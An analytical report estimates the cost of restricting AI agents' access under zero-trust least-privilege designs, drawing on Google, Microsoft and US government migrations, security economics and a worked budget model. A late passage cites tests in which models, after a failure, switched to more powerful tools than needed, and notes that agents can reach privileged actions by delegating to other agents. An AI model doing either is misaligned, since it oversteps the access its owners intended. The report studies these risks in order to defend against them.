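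Finally, a test runs for hours or days on systems that don't change, so it doesn't measure the work a company does each year to correct the rules as its software changes and its agents get new duties.

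## Where organizations cut corners, and why

Companies that give agents broad access are repeating some of the shortcuts that Google, Microsoft and the US government took with people and older software. In the table, "documented" means a published account describes at least one instance of the shortcut, even if the organization later corrected it. "Avoided" means an account explains how the organization prevented the shortcut, and "not reported" means the accounts don't show whether the organization took it.

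| Shortcut | Google | US civilian agencies | US Defense Department | Microsoft | AI agents today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete inventory | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Exceptions without an expiry date or owner | Documented | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Documented |
| Permissions copied from a person or an older account | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Documented |
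| Monitoring that never becomes blocking | Avoided | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Coverage limited to easy systems | Documented | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Human approval in place of narrower access | Documented | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Documented |

Google's column has the fewest gaps, probably because its engineers wrote more openly than the others about what went wrong. The other organizations may have taken the same shortcuts and published less about them.

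### An incomplete inventory

Organizations are tempted to buy security tools before tracing every account and its owner, because the tracing can take years and produces nothing that most staff would notice. The missing records then cause trouble at every later step. Some of the gaps are basic. In November 2026, GAO told the Department of Health and Human Services to finish identifying its assets and the people and programs that use them.

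Google audited its devices before it moved them, but it later lost track of which work still needed the old network. Google (2019) advises companies to start by addressing the organizational problems that make such records unreliable, and to inventory services, owners and security exceptions as well as devices.

Waiting for a complete inventory isn't sensible, since NIST warns that one may be impossible. A company can reasonably start with the systems it understands if it also lists the accounts it can't explain, makes someone responsible for shortening that list, and stops creating accounts without an owner. It should soon require an owner for each agent too, while it still has few of them, since many organizations have already lost track of their agents.

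### Exceptions with no end date

An open-ended exception lets the security team move on without negotiating a deadline with the people who depend on the old system. But without a required renewal, nobody has to explain why the exception still exists, and exceptions can spread as they did at Google.

Exceptions are reasonable when no replacement exists yet. Gonçalves and colleagues recommend that each exception have an expiry date and a support team, and that the team run a separate process to decide who is eligible. If no team supports the work, they want executives to either provide support or end the work.

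Setting a date is hard when nobody can predict how long a repair will take. Organizations can instead use a list closed to new entries, like Microsoft's for pinned certificates.

With agents, this shortcut often means leaving credentials in place after a pilot is abandoned, without recording them as exceptions. This should be easy to prevent, because a pilot usually has a planned end date and its credentials can be set to expire that day.

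### Permissions copied from someone else

Copying an employee's permissions saves the work of deciding what an agent needs, but the agent also inherits every mistake in them. If the clerk at the invoice company once covered for a colleague in payroll and kept the access, her agent can read the payroll too. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), a paper on Google's next access design, describes this as a new opportunity for attackers, since a user's permissions are often broader than they should be.

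Google had a good reason to copy its old network assignments, because it wanted to avoid disrupting existing work. A new agent has no existing work to disrupt, so its owner can give it almost no access at first and add permissions when tasks fail. Copied permissions are therefore hard to justify for an agent except in a short trial on test data.

Valente and Zalewski hope to reduce the work of writing narrow permissions. In their design, AI uses personnel and project records to work out what each person is doing. It might find, for example, that an employee currently needs the data of only three customers. The company could then apply the same limit to her agent. Google is still moving to this design, and it will work only if the records are accurate.

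### Monitoring without blocking

A rule that only logs forbidden connections can't lock anyone out, so the security team avoids many complaints. Meanwhile, the old access stays open to intruders, and employees can start new work that depends on it. Google avoided this problem by setting thresholds in advance for when blocking would begin.

In November 2025, Microsoft was still only recording connections to many of its cloud resources. This may be a normal stage in a large project, but without a date or threshold for ending it, outsiders can't tell whether it is temporary.

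Monitoring alone is less useful when agents are involved, because they handle data too fast for manual oversight or later review, as Valente and Zalewski argue. The theft of Cloudflare's support cases was over in minutes, so a report the next morning would have helped only with the clean-up.

A fixed trial period is still useful for finding out what a new rule would break. The invoice company could block changes to bank details from the first day, since the agent never needs to make them, and only log its other unexpected requests for a month.

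### Stopping after the easy systems

Starting with the easy systems makes sense because it protects many people quickly and gives the team practice. It becomes a shortcut when the money or the managers' interest runs out before the harder ones are moved. The organization then has to maintain the old design alongside the new one, as Google did for years, and an intruder can look for whatever the new one doesn't cover.

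The evidence from government is less clear. The Defense Department has not published which applications its components still have to move. GAO's count of civilian agencies with unfinished security tools doesn't show whether the systems left unprotected were the difficult ones.

Partial coverage was common before most companies had AI agents. In late 2023, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2024) surveyed 303 security leaders whose organizations had adopted a zero-trust strategy or planned to. Most estimated that the strategy covered, or would cover, half or less of their organization's systems and reduce its overall risk by a quarter or less. Only 16% said it would cover 75% or more, while 11% expected it to cover less than 10%.

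Zero trust covered half of the systems but only a quarter of the risk. Gartner analyst John Watts attributes the gap to the large share of an organization's risk that zero trust can't control. Another possible explanation is that companies protected the less important half of their systems.

Gartner also found that 56% of the organizations were pursuing zero trust mainly because the industry considers it best practice. An organization without a more specific reason may have trouble deciding which difficult systems are worth the effort.

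When a difficult system can't be migrated yet, the organization can still limit the damage. Google compromised by using a VPN for its hardest cases, which was a better interim step than leaving them on the old network.

### Human approval in place of narrower access

An approval prompt can make up for a missing feature. If the payment system offers only full access, the invoice company can have the clerk confirm each action the agent takes there instead of changing the system. The clerk then has to spend time on approvals every day, and she will probably check less carefully as the prompts accumulate, as the testers in Anthropic's study did.

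Google used approval in a similar way for temporary workers and vendors. They could stay on the old network if a manager requested it, but the request didn't narrow their access there.

Valente and Zalewski want to interrupt people less often and match each check to the risk. The system might ask a user to explain why she needs a file, touch her security key, or get a manager's approval for a bulk export.

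In one example, a sales agent tries to read a sensitive strategy document. The older BeyondCorp check allows the request because the agent and its user both have valid credentials and permission to read sales reports. The new check also takes into account that the user works only on financial-services accounts in one region, and that the company uses the document only for financial reporting.

Human approval works well as a permanent control for decisions that are rare, serious and easy to understand, such as a change to a supplier's bank details. For routine actions, it is reasonable only as a temporary step while somebody builds the narrower permission that will replace it.

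### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose the invoice company decides to build that narrower permission. The payment system team has to create a read-only login, test it, and deal with complaints when something breaks. If the change prevents a fraud, the whole company benefits, but nobody will know because the fraud never happened. At the end of the year, the team's manager can show only several weeks of work and a delayed project.

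Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do. He expected trouble wherever the people able to protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails.

Cash machines were his main example. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

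Anderson also explained why software makers tolerate excessive access. An operating system succeeds by attracting developers, and strict access controls make developers' work harder. Windows NT had such controls, but most of its applications ran with administrator privileges or needed equally powerful services. Companies that sell AI agents face similar pressure, because an agent that works after one click is easier to sell than one that needs a list of permissions first.

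His examples mostly involve separate parties, such as a bank and its customers. Departments of the same company share an employer, who can change which of them bears the burden. Microsoft linked part of its senior leaders' pay to security. Google's long-tail team took over the project management and standard migration work that other teams would have had to learn. Peck and colleagues write that top managers must actively support the change, and that the leaders of each affected area should commit their experts' time to it.

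Those managers may not see the problem in their budgets. In Gartner's survey, 78% of organizations adopting zero trust said it took less than a quarter of their cybersecurity budget. But a security budget usually leaves out the time that the owners of other systems spend adapting them.

Managers can also make the benefit easier to see. Watts recommends measuring specific results, such as a reduction in how far malware can spread through the network. The invoice company could count how many people and programs can change bank details. That number would fall as soon as the payment team finished its work, even if no one attempted fraud.

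Incentives are harder to fix between companies. Salesloft was in charge of the tokens Drift held, but its customers lost the data, some of which came from their own clients. Incentives don't explain every gap, though. Google wanted an accurate device inventory and paid for one, but still had trouble with replaced motherboards.

### When a shortcut is the efficient choice

Full coverage can cost more than the losses it prevents, and in that case an organization is right to leave some systems uncovered. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how a company could decide how much to spend on security.

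Their model starts with the loss a company should expect if it spends nothing more on protecting a set of information. That loss is the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the damage it would do. Spending more makes an attack less likely to succeed, but each dollar helps less than the one before. The company should stop when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

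In one case from the article, a company faces an expected loss of $400,000 and any attack would succeed. The first $100,000 spent on security would halve the chance that an attack succeeds, reducing the expected loss by $200,000. Another $100,000 would lower the chance from a half to a third and save only about $67,000. The company should therefore spend the first $100,000 and accept the remaining risk.

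Gordon and Loeb examined two families of formulas for how spending reduces vulnerability. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. In one family, some information is so vulnerable that protecting it isn't worthwhile, because the money would make too little difference. A company could use this argument to justify leaving part of its long tail alone.

The well-known 37% limit isn't a universal rule, though the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2007) described spending more than that as generally uneconomical. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed cases that meet all the original conditions and justify spending almost 50% of the expected loss. With one technical condition relaxed, the figure approaches 100%.

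Willemson's cases assume that enough spending can eliminate some threats completely. Removing access can do this, since nobody can break in through an account that no longer exists. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* extends the model over time and also finds a higher efficient level of protection than in the original.

The model's other assumptions matter more for access control than the exact percentage. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company already has basic security in place, so new spending brings no new fixed costs. A zero-trust migration has large fixed costs, including the inventory and the policy service, which can make the project uneconomical for a small company. But once a company has paid those costs, protecting one more system may be cheap.

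The model also covers only one set of information at a time and leaves out risks that several sets share. Microsoft's forgotten test environment probably contained little of value, so the model would have called for spending almost nothing to protect it, but intruders used it to reach the company's email.

The model also holds the probability of an attack constant. Gordon and Loeb note an exception that applies to least privilege. If every employee with access counts as a possible threat, restricting access reduces the threat itself, a benefit the model leaves out. The model also excludes catastrophic losses and counts only the company's own losses, so harm to customers or suppliers matters only if the company pays for it.

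The efficiency argument is therefore sound for a shortcut someone has examined, but much weaker for one nobody chose. A company can't estimate the loss from an agent it doesn't know it has, or from an old account whose connections nobody has traced. The invoice company could reasonably leave an archive of scanned receipts behind a shared password after checking that the archive holds nothing sensitive and connects to nothing else, but it would need a much better reason to do the same with the payment system.

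## Estimating the cost for one company

To judge whether leaving a system uncovered is efficient, a company needs to know what covering it would cost. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026), a paper on small and medium-sized businesses, blames inaccurate zero-trust budgets partly on the lack of any standard way to calculate them. The migrations at Google, Microsoft and the US agencies don't supply a method either, but they do show which kinds of work to count:

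> cost = inventory + (easy systems × work on each) + (hard systems × work on each) + exception upkeep + approval time + yearly operation

The first three terms are one-time costs and the other three recur, so the total depends on how many years the company counts. The totals below cover three years.

Some of these inputs have stronger evidence than others. A *documented* input comes directly from a published source. An *inferred* input is derived from published evidence by calculation or judgment. An *assumed* input is a plausible guess, which a company should replace with its own number.

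### 300 systems and 200 agents

We assume a company with 300 systems and 200 AI agents. Of the systems, 240 are easy, meaning that they support standard sign-in and already offer fairly narrow permissions. The other 60 are hard, like a payment system whose only login gives full access. We infer the one-fifth share of hard systems from Gonçalves and colleagues' report that the last 20% of Google's migration took disproportionate effort. We also assume that an easy system takes 2 engineer-weeks of work and a hard one takes 20.

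- Easy systems: 240 × 2 = 480 engineer-weeks
- Hard systems: 60 × 20 = 1,200 engineer-weeks
- Total: 1,680 engineer-weeks, or about 37 engineer-years at 46 working weeks a year

The hard fifth takes 71% of the work.

Both figures have some support. Matt Topper writes in GovLoop's *Why Federal Identity Programs Stall at App Onboarding* that connecting an application to an agency's identity system takes weeks if it is simple and months if it is complex. Topper runs a company that sells tools for this job. He is also probably describing elapsed time, and engineers may spend much of it waiting for approval.

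Romine, Kary and McConaughy describe one hard system in more detail in *ILS-S Onboards to the new ICAM Solution*. The Air Force connected a supply system with over 18,000 users to a central tool for managing access, and had to redesign how the system created and changed accounts. They give the project a five-month timeline but don't give the team's size. One engineer working throughout would put in close to the assumed 20 weeks of work, while a team of five would put in about 100. The Air Force had scheduled the work to begin in early 2023 and finished it in December 2024, so a company that plans on five months for such a system may wait much longer.

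### What an engineer costs

The median US software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employers also pay for benefits. The bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) reports that wages made up 68.5% of what private employers spent on full-time workers in June 2026. Dividing the salary by that share gives a total cost of about $199,000 a year per developer.

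This is slightly too high, because the bureau counts paid leave as a benefit and an annual salary already includes it. But it also leaves out equipment, office space and managers' time. A round $200,000 is close enough, and comes to about $4,350 per engineer-week. At that rate, the 1,680 engineer-weeks cost $7.3 million. Using the bureau's median for information security analysts, $129,180, would lower the total by 5%, far less than the uncertainty about the 20 weeks.

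A few systems could cost far more than the average. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) lists a $14.8 million award to modernize identity and access for FHA Connection, the system mortgage lenders use to deal with the Federal Housing Administration. That would pay for about 3,400 engineer-weeks. The system has many outside users, and the project may include much besides access control, but a company with even one such system among its 60 should budget for it separately.

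### Ten approvals a day, or a hundred

If each of the 200 agents asks for 10 approvals a day, and people work 230 days a year, the agents ask for 460,000 approvals a year. At 30 seconds each, these take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two person-years. The approvers are ordinary employees, so the documented average of $54 per hour worked for full-time private-sector staff is a better measure of their cost than an engineer's salary. At that rate, the approvals cost about $207,000 a year.

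At 100 approvals per agent per day, the same agents would require 21 person-years and $2.1 million annually. That rate is not extreme, since Zverev and colleagues measured 1.84 approvals per completed task with their browser agents. At that average, an agent would reach 10 approvals after five or six tasks and 100 after about 54.

The time spent on each approval matters as much as the number of approvals. Thirty seconds is long enough to read a supplier's name and an amount, but not to compare new bank details with a contract. Tired approvers would take less time, so the company would appear to save money while its protection got worse.

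### Inventory, exceptions and operation

These terms have the least evidence behind them.

For the inventory, engineers find an owner for each of the 500 systems and agents and record what the system or agent can reach and what it needs to reach. At an assumed two engineer-days each, this takes 200 engineer-weeks and costs $870,000.

If half of the hard systems have an exception at any given time, and each exception takes an engineer-week a year to monitor, review and renew, exceptions cost only $130,000 a year in total. Keeping one exception costs about $4,350 a year and fixing the system behind it costs $87,000, so a manager who looks only at the budget could renew the exception for 20 years before spending as much as the repair would cost. Like most budgets, the formula leaves out the risk of keeping the exception in place.

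This estimate puts the annual cost of operation, including licenses, at 20% of the one-off cost. GAO reports that about 80% of federal IT spending goes to operating and maintaining systems, or four dollars for every dollar spent on anything new. At 20% a year, operating costs would take 20 years to reach four times the one-off cost, so the estimate may be low. But obsolete systems that are expensive to keep running inflate the federal figure.

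*GCSS-Army rolls out audit-compliant identity governance integration system* (Martino, 2025) gives an idea of what this work involved for an Army logistics system with more than 100,000 users. In about three months after the Army introduced new access management software, users submitted over 33,000 access requests, staff processed about 22,000 approvals, and nearly 12,500 people lost access because their authorization was invalid or outdated. If we assume each approval took ten minutes, the approvals alone took about two person-years of work. Some of this was probably an initial rush.

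### Low, middle and high totals

The low and high columns change the assumed inputs and keep the numbers of systems and agents the same.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory work per system or agent | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days | Assumed |
| Work per easy system | 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | Assumed |
| Work per hard system | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 40 weeks | Assumed |
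| Share of systems that are hard | 20% | 20% | 20% | Inferred |
| Cost of an engineer-year | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | Inferred |
| Open exceptions | 15 | 30 | 60 | Assumed |
| Yearly work per exception | 1 week | 1 week | 2 weeks | Assumed |
| Approvals per agent per day | 2 | 10 | 100 | Assumed |
| Time per approval | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Assumed |
| Approver's cost per hour | $54 | $54 | $54 | Documented |
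| Yearly operation, as a share of one-off cost | 10% | 20% | 30% | Assumed |

The results are in millions of dollars, and rounding causes small differences in the sums.

| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Easy systems | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Hard systems | 2.6 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| **One-off cost** | **4.1** | **8.2** | **16.8** |
| Exception upkeep, per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
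| Approval time, per year | under 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Operation, per year | 0.4 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| **Yearly cost** | **0.5** | **2.0** | **7.6** |
| **One-off cost plus three years** | **5.6** | **14.1** | **39.7** |

The high total is seven times the low one. The inputs are unlikely to all be bad at once, but bad ones tend to occur together, because a company with poor records will probably also discover more hard systems and need more exceptions.

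The formula leaves out tasks that fail because of a restriction. Suppose each agent attempts 20 tasks a day, 5% fail because of restrictions, and an employee needs ten minutes to finish each failed task. That would cost about $414,000 a year, twice as much as the approvals in the middle case. Extra computing at the rates Zverev and colleagues estimated could add another $200,000 to $700,000.

Published totals are only a weak check. *Zero Trust Architecture: A Systematic Literature Review* (2025) cites an older budget of $45,000 for a company with about 100 employees and notes that the figure has since risen. That sum would pay for about ten engineer-weeks, enough for five easy systems. A small firm that rents all its software from large cloud providers might not need much more, but a single hard system would cost nearly twice that budget. The federal zero-trust awards of $5.7 million to $29.8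 million are closer to the middle one-off cost of $8.2 million, though they went to agencies of very different sizes and mostly left out staff time.

### Which inputs matter most

Applied to the 1,680 engineer-weeks of work on systems, some changes make much more difference than others.

| Change | Engineer-weeks | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Easy work takes half as long | 1,440 | −14% |
| Hard work takes half as long | 1,080 | −36% |
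| 30 easy systems turn out to be hard | 2,220 | +32% |
| 30 hard systems turn out to be easy | 1,140 | −32% |
| Hard systems need 25% more work | 1,980 | +18% |

Each system that a company wrongly counts as easy adds 18 weeks, or about $78,000. The company should therefore have engineers try to connect a sample of its systems before it refines any other number. The sample should be random, because a team left to choose will probably start with the easy ones.

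### Why agents might cost less than employees

All of this borrows from experience with employees and older software. Agents differ from them in ways that could make the estimate too high.

Most agents are too new for anyone to depend on all their permissions, whereas an employee may have used an application for ten years and built half her job around it.

A company that has finished a zero-trust migration can also reuse much of it. The Air Force's supply system finished the first phase of its project quickly because it already used a suitable service for identifying users. But Topper complains that agencies have central identity systems and still face a long queue of applications to connect to them. Reuse saves the most work if the earlier migration also narrowed permissions inside the applications. If it did that for 30 of the 60 hard systems, so that each of those needed only two more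 weeks, the work would fall by 32%.

Agents also don't get annoyed at having to consider the risk of each request, which security designers have long wanted people to do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a 2004 proposal to give staff in the US intelligence community tokens to spend on access, with riskier access requiring more tokens. Designers of later schemes worried that constant decisions about prices would burden users, and that people would use up their budgets before the budgets expired.

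The paper proposes to revive the idea for agents, which can consider a price at every step without tiring. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each extra permission draws on a budget for as long as the agent holds it. In one possible scale, permission to read uses 1 unit, permission to write uses 3, and permission to change settings uses 9. The price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as reading untrusted text, holding sensitive data, and being able to send or change things. It is multiplied by 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and by 3 when it has two. The agent can't get the third, however much budget it has left. Extra access expires automatically, and when the budget runs out, the owner gets one combined request.

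This could replace many small approvals with a few larger ones, but nobody has yet shown how well it works. At the invoice company, an agent that had read a supplier's email and a confidential invoice in the same session could not send the reply, so the clerk would have to send it or the company would have to divide the job. Somebody would also have to set a baseline and a limit for each of the 200 agents, which would add to the work of the inventory.

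Tolerance of friction also has a drawback. When an employee can't open a file, they complain and the company learns that a rule may be wrong, whereas an agent may just try another tool. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites tests in which models became more likely, after a temporary failure, to choose a more powerful tool than they needed. For example, if the payment system's read-only connection times out, the agent might switch to one that can also make payments. The company saves on support calls but has to check the logs for such workarounds.

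### How much cheaper AI makes the integration

AI can also now quickly and cheaply write the code that connects systems to the new checks, which is the best reason to expect lower costs than Google or Microsoft had. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent migrated pieces of old code in an average of just under five minutes, at an average cost of $4.19 each. Even if a real integration needed a thousand times as much computing, it would cost less than a week of an engineer's time.

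The savings in total time have been smaller. *SDAD* (2026) describes an early Google study in which three developers used a language model on 39 code migrations. The model wrote about three quarters of the changes, and participants estimated that the work took about half as long as before. People still decided what to migrate and whether each change would fit with everything else. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports that an AI system migrated 5,359 files in three months. People accepted about 87% of its code unchanged, but human review was the main bottleneck.

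Better models don't necessarily remove this bottleneck. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) describes six months with a system that produced changes much faster than the teams responsible for the code could review, test and deploy them. Those teams also had more urgent work. Restricting an agent's access is likely to face similar delays, because for the team that runs the payment system, it is also unrequested work with no deadline of its own.

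If AI halves only the easy work, the company saves 14%. If coding makes up half of the work on every system, easy or hard, and AI cuts coding time to zero, the company saves 50% and still needs 840 engineer-weeks. To save more, the company would need AI to shorten the rest of the work, including the search for owners and hidden dependencies.

Software can help find owners when a record exists. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a tool that finds devices that have stopped reporting, looks up their owners in company data and drafts emails to them. Where the record is blank, a current model could search old support tickets and code histories for likely names, probably faster than a person could. But someone still has to accept responsibility, and at Google, getting someone to do so sometimes required an appeal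 to senior managers.

Dependencies are harder to trace. The Bloomberg engineers warn that a tool that analyzes only the source code, and not the running program, gives an incomplete picture. AI agents make this worse because part of their behavior isn't in the code. *AgentFlow* (2026) points out that an agent may reach a privileged action only by delegating to another agent. For example, the invoice agent might have no access to payroll but could pass a question to a reporting agent that has access. An AI tool could trace many such routes by combining code with logs, but it could easily miss a connection that someone uses once a year.

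AI probably shortens the search, but there is no measurement of how much to put into the formula. A cautious company would halve its estimate for the easy work, leave the hard work at 20 weeks, and revise that figure after completing its first few hard systems.

### Why agents might cost more

The number of agents can grow much faster than the number of employees. If the company's 200 agents double every year, there will be 1,600 in three years. At 10 approvals per agent per day, approvals would then take about 17 person-years annually instead of two, and registering the 1,400 new agents at two days each would cost $2.4 million. The work on the company's systems would hardly change, since many agents can use the same read-only login for the payment system.

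Those are only the agents the company knows about. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that organizations tend to underestimate how many unapproved systems they have. The paper's detector recognizes agents on employees' computers mainly by the remote service they contact. It helps a company count its agents, but not find out what each one is for.

Agents also change tasks more often than employees change jobs, so access by role suits them poorly. Companies settled for it with people because nobody could adjust access for every task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an ordinary access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. But its next task might be to repair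 a program, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve a different repository. Noyan argues that narrowing access by task is at least feasible for agents, because their tasks arrive as text that software can read.

Finally, agents need finer permissions than most systems offer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the levels at which a company has to apply least privilege. For the invoice agent, they would mean deciding:

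- which tools it can see at all
- whether the current step requires the tool it has chosen
- which supplier, recipient or amount it may enter
- how much of the record comes back, and with which fields hidden
- what it may pass on to another agent

Most companies decide only which applications a human clerk can open. If the more detailed restrictions for an AI agent add 25% to the work on each hard system, the total rises by 18%. They could easily add more where an outside vendor owns the system.

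Employee migrations are therefore a reasonable guide to the part of the cost that comes from systems. The payment system, for example, has a single login and no owner whether the company is restricting a clerk or an agent. Migrations are much less useful for estimating the part that comes from the agents, which depends on how many there are, what they do and how often they request approval. In the middle case, most of the cost comes from systems, so the comparison holds fairly well. It would not hold for a company with thousands of busy agents, which would learn more from a month of its own approval logs than from Google's twelve-year migration.

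### Restricting agents at launch or later

The company could give each agent narrow permissions from the start, or give it broad ones and cut them back once it has proved useful. Gonçalves and colleagues found that people come to depend on ambient privilege, so cutting permissions later probably costs more, but the accounts of the four migrations don't measure the difference in cost.

The Air Force project included some work that only a retrofit requires. Romine and colleagues write that the team had to copy existing users' details into a new structure and build a system to keep the old and new records synchronized until the switch. The switch succeeded and disrupted fewer than 1% of users. A new system with no users would not have needed this work, but Romine and colleagues don't say how much of the five months it took.

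Waiting to restrict agents spares a company from spending time on those it will soon abandon. In EMA's survey, about 30% of agent pilots had stopped for good or paused indefinitely. At the assumed two days per agent, restricting all 200 at launch takes 400 days. If the company later abandons 60 of them, waiting saves time only if retrofitting each of the other 140 takes less than about 2.9 days, and the company would have to accept the risk in the meantime. A retrofit would probably take over a day longer than restricting an agent at launch, because the company would have to find out what the working agent actually uses, warn the people who rely on it and test the change.

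Even so, this is a small part of the budget. If a retrofit took six days per agent, it would cost about $730,000 for the 140 surviving agents, compared with $350,000 for restricting all 200 at launch. The company could save more by limiting which systems the agents may use. A migration for employees has to cover all 60 hard systems because employees already depend on them. New agents don't yet depend on any, so if their work requires only 20, the company can refuse access to the other 40. This cuts the work on systems from 1,680 engineer-weeks to 880 and saves about $3.5 million, though some of that spending is only postponed if the agents later need the other systems.
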